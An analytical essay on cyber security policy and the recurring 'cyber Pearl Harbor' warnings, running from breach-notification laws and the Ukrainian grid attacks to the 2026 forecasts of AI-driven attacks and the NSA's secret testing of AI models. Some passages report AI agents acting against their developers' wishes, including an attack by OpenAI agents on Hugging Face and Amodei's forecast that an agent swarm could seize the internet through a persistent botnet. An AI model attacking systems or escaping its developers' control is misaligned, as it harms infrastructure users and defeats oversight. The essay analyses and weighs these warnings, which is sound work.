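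Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Victims choose whether to report, so the true totals are unknown. Investment scams accounted for more than $6.5 billion of the 2024 figure. These scams mostly work by persuading people to send money, which better software does little to prevent.

### Which policies helped

Breach-notification laws are among the few cyber security policies that researchers have tested properly. Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, rather than breach counts, because the laws themselves change how many breaches are counted. They compared states that had adopted a law with states that had not yet adopted one. The laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 per cent on average. An early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction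 of only 2 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

The laws were never likely to have a large effect, because only 12 to 35 per cent of identity theft was traced to companies in the surveys and case files that the researchers cite. A notice may also prompt people to check their accounts and complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research that distinguishes between these laws. Some require companies to inform regulators as well as customers, for example, and the laws differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still called the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

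Schwarcz and Wolff explain why insurers mostly failed to improve security. Many people had expected them to do it by charging careless companies more, as they do with careless drivers. But insurers had little data on past attacks, and they judged applicants by questionnaires that couldn't show whether a company had set up its protections correctly. They based premiums mainly on revenue and industry instead, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes kept the findings out of the records in case someone sued, so insurers couldn't learn which protections had failed. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

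The American government has been slow to follow its own auditors' advice. The Government Accountability Office has listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. In 2024 it reported that agencies had carried out 1,043 of the 1,610 cyber security recommendations it had made since 2010, leaving 567 undone. Some of those were recent, and counting them gives trivial and vital advice equal weight. Still, presidents and defence secretaries described the danger as grave throughout those years, and even their own departments did not carry out all the recommendations.

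Treating cyber security as national security plausibly produced some gains. It brought budgets and new agencies, including CISA, which publishes a list of flaws that attackers are using and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. Sharing information probably helped cut detection times, since most of Mandiant's clients still learned of intrusions from outsiders in 2024. The monitoring products that companies bought must have helped too, but alarming speeches may have persuaded some boards to buy them, so nobody can fully separate the two influences.

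Gains from engineering are easier to trace. Google halved the number of memory-safety flaws in Android, such as those that let an overlong name spill into neighbouring memory, largely by writing new code in languages that prevent them. Liability rules worked for payment cards, and neither they nor Google's change needed emergency powers or secrecy. From October 2015 American card networks made shops without chip readers pay for certain counterfeit card fraud, and Visa reported that such fraud fell by 76 per cent in three years at shops that had installed the readers. Criminals partly moved to online purchases, where the chip doesn't help.

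The military part of the response has the least evidence behind it. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, argue that constantly disrupting adversaries may hinder them but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, go further and blame military and intelligence leadership for excessive secrecy and lasting tension with private companies. Their main example is the flaw WannaCry exploited, which the NSA had kept secret.

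### Why no "cyber Pearl Harbor" has come

No cyberattack has crippled a country in the thirty-five years since Schwartau's testimony. Perhaps defences worked, attackers held back, such attacks are too difficult and achieve too little to be worthwhile, or everyone has been lucky. The explanation matters for policy, because if attackers are only waiting for a war, their restraint so far is very weak evidence of what will happen when one starts.

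*Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), by the political scientist Thomas Rid, made the best-known case that people had misunderstood the threat. Following Clausewitz, Rid defined an act of war as one that is violent, forces an enemy to do something, and serves a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions. Rid classed the political attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states have always practised, and argued that computers often make these activities less violent. John Stone replied in 2013 that destroying machinery can be an act of war even if nobody dies. Rid's definition also doesn't settle whether a cyberattack could cause a disaster, since a blackout that killed thousands would be a catastrophe even if it didn't count as war.

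Lennart Maschmeyer explained in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why cyber operations usually disappoint the states that launch them. In his account, attackers have to work secretly inside systems that someone else designed and controls, so they can improve speed, intensity or control only at the expense of the others. A fast operation leaves little time to study the target, so its effect is likely to be weak or unpredictable. A more damaging one needs deeper access, which takes longer and gives the victim more chances to notice. Attackers can also give up control, as Russia did with NotPetya, but then the program may hit their own country's companies.

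*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly lists the time attacks take among the defender's advantages, along with the attacker's risk of provoking escalation. Burton and Lain add that, for terrorists, hacking produces no dramatic pictures and is hard to claim credit for, because it is hard to prove who did it. They also note that most terrorist groups lacked the skill for anything beyond vandalism.

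To argue for luck, Geer cited an incident from 2001. One week after the attacks of 11 September, a program called Nimda spread across the internet faster than any before it and left a back door on the machines it infected. An older virus that made modems dial 911 repeatedly was still available online. Geer argued that if someone had sent it through Nimda's back doors, the United States would have had no emergency telephone service by morning. The scenario resembles the one from Eligible Receiver that George Smith mocked, but it doesn't depend on fooling anybody. Nobody tested it, and Geer conceded that it would have caused a collapse of public confidence rather than a physical disaster.

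Geer also denied that each quiet year makes an attack less likely. He was right that a quiet year does not reduce the danger, but it is evidence against the more alarming estimates of it. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 per cent every year since 1991, the chance of getting through thirty-five years without one would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be 49 per cent. The record therefore makes it hard to believe that disaster was ever as close as some officials said, but it is only weak evidence against an annual risk of 2 per cent. It is also a poorer guide to the future if the danger has been growing.

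### Ukraine's power grid

In December 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had broken in months earlier with infected email attachments, then stolen passwords and studied the control systems. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers remotely while operators watched the cursors move across their screens. The hackers also wiped computers and jammed a call centre so that customers couldn't report the blackout. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

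A year later the same group used a program that could operate breakers automatically. It cut roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would damage machinery, but that mistakes in the code had prevented this.

These attacks fit Maschmeyer's argument well. The attackers worked for months but caused blackouts of only a few hours, with no visible political gain, and the more ambitious attempt, in 2016, failed at its most dangerous step. Luck may have played a part in that failure, since a more careful programmer might have caught the mistakes. The attacks also show that equipment people can still operate by hand is a kind of defence, even though it doesn't keep hackers out.

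Restraint is a weak explanation for the period after Russia invaded. In April 2022 Ukrainian specialists and the security company ESET found a new version of the program inside an energy company and stopped it before it cut the power. Hackers caused an outage that October, but missile strikes hit the grid at the same time. In November Russian missiles and drones left about 10 million people without electricity. A government willing to do that had no reason to keep its hackers from attacking the grid, so either they couldn't do comparable damage or Ukrainian defenders stopped them.

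### Colonial Pipeline and Volt Typhoon

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American east coast. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into its business network with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. The ransomware didn't reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. Drivers hoarded petrol and thousands of filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the government recovered roughly half of it. According to Healey and Jain, most of the emergencies that American states and national governments have declared over cyber incidents were for fuel shortages from this attack.

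Colonial's defences failed, and after twenty years of warnings about infrastructure, the compromised account still had no second login check. The attack also counts against the claim that such attacks are hard, since criminals stopped the pipeline without trying to. But they could not have counted on the company's decision to shut it, and a military planner needs an effect that arrives on the right day. DarkSide said that it wanted money and not trouble for society, though it had reason to say so once it had attracted the FBI's attention. The shortage was over within weeks. Afterwards the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, imposed the first compulsory cyber security rules on pipelines.

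In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it called Volt Typhoon. The group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States, including on Guam, where American forces would operate in a war over Taiwan. It mostly used the networks' own administrative tools, which left little malicious software to find. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. China denied involvement.

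Restraint best explains the lack of damage here. The defences failed to keep the hackers out, and five years without damage is too long to be luck. China had little to gain by causing blackouts in peacetime, since that would have exposed its access and invited retaliation. Access alone doesn't let an attacker do lasting damage, as the Russians found in 2016, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much the group had prepared. But the slowness that Maschmeyer describes matters less to an attacker who can do the slow work years before a war. Sceptics who cite the lack of damage therefore have a good argument against the warnings about terrorists, but a weak one against the warnings about China.

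### The millennium bug

People had the same argument about a quiet outcome after 1 January 2000. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so in 2000 a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 might subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Nobody knew how many such programs there were or what depended on them. John Hamre, who had announced the results of Eligible Receiver, predicted "nasty surprises around the globe", and Britain put its armed forces on standby. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and very little went wrong.

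Burton and Lain call the Y2K bug a "damp squib" and describe the fear of it as part of the securitization of the internet. They quote the economist John Quiggin, who considered the fear a moral panic, driven by the tendency of politicians and the media to overstate unfamiliar dangers. Sceptics also point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and had little more trouble. Engineers who did the repairs answer that little went wrong because of their work. Less prepared countries relied less on computers and used software that American companies had already corrected.

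Some programs did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield got the ages of pregnant women wrong and miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 of them. American spy satellites stopped delivering usable data for several days because of a faulty repair at a ground station. These failures show that the Y2K bug was real and could hurt people. They stayed local, which counts against the prediction that failures would cascade. However, engineers had already repaired most of the systems through which they might have spread.

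The millennium bug was much easier to prepare for than a cyberattack. Everyone knew the date, no enemy was looking for the programs that engineers had missed, and a company could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. The records of those tests would be the best evidence of what the repairs prevented. Companies were reluctant to release them for fear of lawsuits, and in October 1998 Congress passed a law that gave companies limited protection if they shared them.

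## Warnings of AI-driven cyber catastrophe

People who predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor rarely said when it would happen, so a year without one could not prove them wrong. The millennium bug, by contrast, had a known date. Several warnings about AI in 2026 also came with deadlines, which makes them easier to check, though their predictions aren't always clear.

The best-known earlier warning about AI came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. Like the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", the statement compared a new danger to ones people already understood, but it gave no date and did not explain how AI would kill anyone. By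 2026 the warnings were more concrete, and many described a cyberattack on banks, power and water, as the exercises of the 1990s had.

### A Senate hearing and an open letter

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that General Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, had said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...". SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. The Economist quoted the remark accurately, but people on social media dropped the context and claimed that AI had hacked the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, the journalist who wrote the original report had to explain on 21 June that the break-in was an authorized test.

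The claim is hard to interpret even in context. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency had publicly confirmed it and that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved. The public had to rely on an official's account, as with Eligible Receiver. The claim's significance also depends on where the model started. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so a model that testers had placed inside one with an ordinary user's password would have had a much easier task than a foreign hacker.

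Later that month, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*.

The companies that build the models made a similar forecast on 27 August. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". Its signatories included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

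Much of the letter is practical. It asks organizations to fix their worst weaknesses first, governments to fund help for hospitals and water utilities, and AI companies to give defenders access to their models. It also argues that AI can repair flaws that have accumulated for years. Unlike a blackout scenario, it gives readers something they can do. But TechInformed points out that the letter sets no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts. Many of the signatories also sell the products and services it recommends.

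### A botnet that takes over the internet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most dramatic forecast in September, drawing on an attack by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to an independent assessment that TechInformed describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal damage. But he worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

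Amodei was describing agents that act against their developers' wishes, rather than criminals using AI. Many of the replies came from people who had spent their careers on ordinary hacking. Ciaran Martin, the first chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the forecast "not a credible warning", as Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the botnet would break in, survive, or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, added that Anthropic's best models run only on what are in effect supercomputers, so they could not copy themselves onto hijacked home computers.

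*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected views on both sides. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that a swarm of AI agents, unlike a traditional botnet, needs a constant supply of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker who uses a free model has to pay for the computers. On the other side, researchers at the company Calif had used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

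Madduluri's claim is much easier to believe than Amodei's. NotPetya did that much damage without AI, after starting from one accounting program. Taking over the internet would be much harder, because it runs on many kinds of equipment that don't share the same flaws.

### The "day after" exercises

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing what would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its scenarios "are not treated as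 inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

RAND's players in the 1990s had to decide how the government should respond to an attack, whereas the AI companies, by Curi's account, were preparing largely for public anger at themselves. RAND has also applied the format to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on one such scenario, a robot insurgency, in *Infinite Potential*.

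In November the forecasts spread beyond the AI companies. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cyber security, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year.

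### Lawson's argument

Sean Lawson, who had spent years studying the cyber Pearl Harbor analogy, responded to the report on the exercises within a week. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argued that AI companies were reusing a thirty-year-old script. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic when it comes, and Congress will act only afterward unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people would not worry about nothing.

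Lawson also argued that the script serves the interests of whoever writes it. Lawson compared the exercises to the research that companies sometimes publish as marketing, and considered them useful fiction meant for Congress. Lawson thought such appeals to fear often backfire and then benefit no one.

In the essay, Lawson endorses Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and mentions political scientists who are turning war games into a systematic research method. A hospital that practises working without computers learns something useful whatever causes the next failure, but it is a mistake to offer the exercise as evidence that the simulated failure is coming.

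Some parts of Lawson's argument hold up better than others. Many insiders did tell Curi that a disaster was coming, but OpenAI rejected the word "inevitable". The companies also seem to have expected a political revolt, which is different from panic and might be reasonable if an AI company had caused a blackout.

The record supports Lawson's doubts that Congress can be frightened into acting, since senators blocked the 2012 cyber security bill a month after Panetta's speech. Real disasters have done more to prompt government action. The first compulsory security rules for pipelines followed the Colonial shutdown, and a Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties had cooperated in the 2008 financial crisis and during Covid-19. The companies therefore have good reason to prepare for the laws that might follow a disaster, whatever their motives.

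The most disputed part is the claim that the companies benefit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered similar accusations by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander added that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Frightening Congress is also a risky way to win favourable rules, since some of the proposals Curi lists would pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence.

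That is strong evidence that the leaders are sincere about extinction. It is weaker evidence about power cuts, because the survey didn't cover them and security specialists were among the sharpest critics of Amodei's forecast. Sincere people can also profit from a warning, and neither their sincerity nor their profit shows whether the warning is right.

Around the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks, a House committee and several former officials said that ignoring AI would repeat the "failure of imagination" behind them. In an earlier essay, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) answered that officials in the 1990s had imagined too much. They were preoccupied with cyberterrorism and biological weapons, and the hijackers used neither. Lawson is right about the preoccupation, but it is harder to show that it caused the failure. In August 2001 the president's daily intelligence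 briefing included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", so exotic threats had not completely crowded out the real one.

### Attacks and breaches in the autumn

Attacks that used AI increased after the August letter. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, which suggests that cutting off a model's users is harder than Lee implied. But the centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

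American officials gave less detail. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not name the victims or the attackers. Days earlier CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. These statements support the British finding of a rise, but neither includes a number.

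Curi describes a case in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a single hacker used tools based on Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

Hackers also broke into the CIA, the FBI, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*. In a podcast published on 2 December, Adam Segal, who directs the council's cyber policy programme, said that some of the breaches seemed to be data theft or espionage and that none so far seemed aimed at disruption. But he warned that investigators were still working out who was responsible and why. Iranian hackers, who might want to cause disruption, were among the suspects. There is no public evidence of how much AI contributed.

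The council also reports that, by some counts, ransomware and other destructive attacks had fallen in recent months, even as AI exposed more flaws.

The number of software flaws reported each year has more than doubled, to over 100,000, and the security company VulnCheck credited AI with most of the rise. According to the French technology site Clubic, attackers had exploited only about 1.4 per cent of these flaws, much the same share as before. Any one flaw is therefore about as likely to be exploited as before, but the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. That number may still grow, because attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw.

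### The November outages

For a few days in mid-November, a series of failures looked like the disaster in the scenarios. *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026) lists them. Microsoft's services went down for about 24 hours on Thursday 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. On Monday, United Airlines and Chase Bank had problems, and on Tuesday, the NSA's classified internal network failed.

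Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages caused by "maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. The FAA blamed a new router. In *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 18 November, Segal described a possible indirect role for AI. Researchers had recently used AI to find major bugs in PHP and Java, which thousands of organizations rely on. Companies were under great pressure to install fixes quickly, and a hurried fix can break something else.

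Segal treated this explanation as speculation in that article, but two weeks later thought that the Microsoft outage and many of the other corporate failures seemed to come from patching. VandeHei and Allen also attributed most of the failures to efforts to secure systems. All three are probably right, but Clayton's phrase covers routine maintenance as well as urgent repairs, so officials had not made such a specific claim in public.

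The title of the podcast with Segal, *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, updated Schwartau's 1991 phrase. In The Washington Post, former Pentagon official Brett Goldstein called the outages a "gentle" warning and argued that an enemy would try to do on purpose what a contractor had done by accident. The outages show that one small component can stop a large system, though most services were back within about a day. An attacker would still have to find several such components, break them at the same time, and keep engineers from repairing them.

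If patching caused the failures, some of the disruption came from people acting on the warnings. The August letter had asked organizations to check their repairs "without disrupting essential services", which proved difficult. A day without email or a few hours without flights may be justified to close a flaw that attackers would have used, but nobody has published the figures needed to compare the disruption with the harm from such an attack.

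### How the warnings stood in December

| Warning | Deadline | Can outsiders check it? | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | No, it describes no event | Open |
| Warner on Mythos, June | None; it concerns a past test | No, the results are secret | Unconfirmed |
| Intelligence agencies on overwhelming attacks, June | "Months" | Partly; "overwhelm" is vague | Open |
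| Open letter, August | "The coming months" | Mostly | Fulfilled for frequency, but not clearly for sophistication |
| Amodei on a botnet, September | March to September 2027 | Only if it happens | Open |
| Insiders quoted by Curi, October | April to October 2027 | Yes, if the event is large | Open |
| Bridgewater, November | November 2027 | Yes, roughly | Open |
| Leaders interviewed by VandeHei and Allen, November | May 2028 | Partly; "disruptive" is vague | Open |

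The letter's forecast has been the most accurate, and it was also among the most modest. It predicted more of something that was already happening, whereas most of the unresolved forecasts concern an unprecedented event.

Bridgewater's forecast is the only one with a probability, which makes it the most useful to someone deciding how much to spend on backups. One year can't test it properly, though. If the estimate is right, there is still a two-in-three chance that no such attack will happen by November 2027, so the absence of one wouldn't show that the fear was baseless. Bridgewater was also less certain than the insiders who told Curi to expect a major event. Both could be right, because an attack could cut off a city's water without destabilizing the economy.

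Events may never settle Amodei's forecast, because it concerns what a swarm could do. If the internet is still working in September 2027, Amodei can say that a swarm could have taken it over but developers kept the swarm under control. A controlled test on a closed copy of many networks would be better evidence, if whoever ran it published the method as well as the alarming result.

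## Intelligence agencies and secret testing of AI models

The American government tests how well AI models can attack computer systems but keeps the tests and results secret. The National Security Agency has the main role, although its job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

### How the NSA came to test AI models

Governments first assigned civilians to test AI models. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both remained civilian bodies. The NSA had a smaller role.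 In October 2024 President Biden told it to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that it was holding back Mythos Preview alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model before its release. It then postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness. On 2 June, President Trump privately signed a version with a 30-day review, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

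### What the June order allows

The White House order, EO 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), requires the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber security agency CISA to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

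A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify as a covered model. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this first limited release, which may be well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government could start testing it on 2 August.

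The order doesn't let the government demand a model or block its release, and it rules out any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the order is "voluntary in form" but still creates a substantial apparatus for reviewing models before release.

That apparatus covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. So would a model with modest hacking skills that was seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend.

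A separate agreement covers some of these other risks. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' alignment and any biological and chemical risks, and to have an independent auditor check their controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Each auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never see the findings.

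Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA. Its other members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not release it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only participating companies would get the details. Other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how the reviews work.

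There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might reveal which techniques the NSA finds difficult. Neither reason applies to the rules for testing, such as how a company can dispute a result or what the government may do with a model while it has access. Since officials did not classify the framework, they presumably didn't think publishing it would damage national security. The framework may contain companies' confidential information, but the White House could redact it.

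The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST, the government's standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order has none, so a hospital or bank can't tell whether it qualifies.

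These modest changes would probably catch some technical errors. The research centres would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. The public would learn who could become a trusted partner, but would still not know how dangerous the government thought a model was.

### The encryption findings of 2026

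Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic curve methods depend on the difficulty of finding *s* from *sP*, the same problem that protected Dual_EC_DRBG's secret number. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published post-quantum cryptography standards, which are based on different mathematics. If an AI model found a fast enough way to solve the old problems on ordinary computers, people would need to replace RSA and elliptic curve methods without waiting for a quantum computer.

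Most of what is known about the months before 30 November comes from anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article from 6 December reposted by interstice (2026), reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. A Reuters report, republished by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, adds that Anthropic had held off on such work since October and that Google had nearly stopped in November.

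The accounts differ on the details. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places the order to stop in the week of the NSA's public warning, after the pauses the order supposedly caused. Axios's sources weren't sure that every company had complied.

The episode became public on Monday 30 November, when Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers replied that the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cited discoveries by AI companies and described "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that recent advances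 posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

A weakness that nobody can exploit today may still be urgent, because foreign agencies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and replacing encryption takes years. But people had heard on Monday that the new encryption methods might have a flaw and on Wednesday that they should adopt them at once. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to switch quickly.

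On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the central facts in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Monday's announcement. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. The statement did not mention a pause.

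An American official tried to calm people the same day, telling Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The official was denying the kinds of disaster that featured in the cyber-doom scenarios of the 1990s exercises.

### The reports of 6 December

Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported on Sunday that the NSA was considering much stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. AI companies would also limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that day that the government was right to decide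 who sees such work and when.

Axios made the broader claim that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had publicly acknowledged, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models or explain what a rejection involved. A rejection could mean that officials blocked a release, or only that they asked for better safeguards and the company agreed.

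If officials did block releases, they were informally exercising a power that the June order expressly does not create. An AI company that wants government contracts has good reason to accept an informal refusal. It would also have trouble challenging one in court, because there might be no written decision. The Axios writer compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking".

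In the Copenhagen School's terms, this is an unusual securitization. Officials seem to have told a handful of companies that encryption research was a security threat, and the companies apparently accepted an exceptional measure months before the public heard of any danger. The danger was probably real, since two competing companies found weaknesses independently. But outsiders can't judge how serious it was, just as they couldn't check Senator Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems.

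### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is stronger for a mathematical weakness in cryptography than for most software flaws. A company can often patch a faulty program in weeks, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water companies will probably take longer. Publishing a working attack before these moves are complete would help criminals and spies read messages that nobody could yet protect, including ones they had already recorded.

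Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses once they caught up, a discovery made in early December would stay exclusive until early March, months before even Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish. The gap in cryptography may differ from the general one, and the companies made their discoveries earlier than December. Still, hiding the method can't replace warning people to change their encryption. To its credit, the NSA did warn them, and sooner than the companies had expected.

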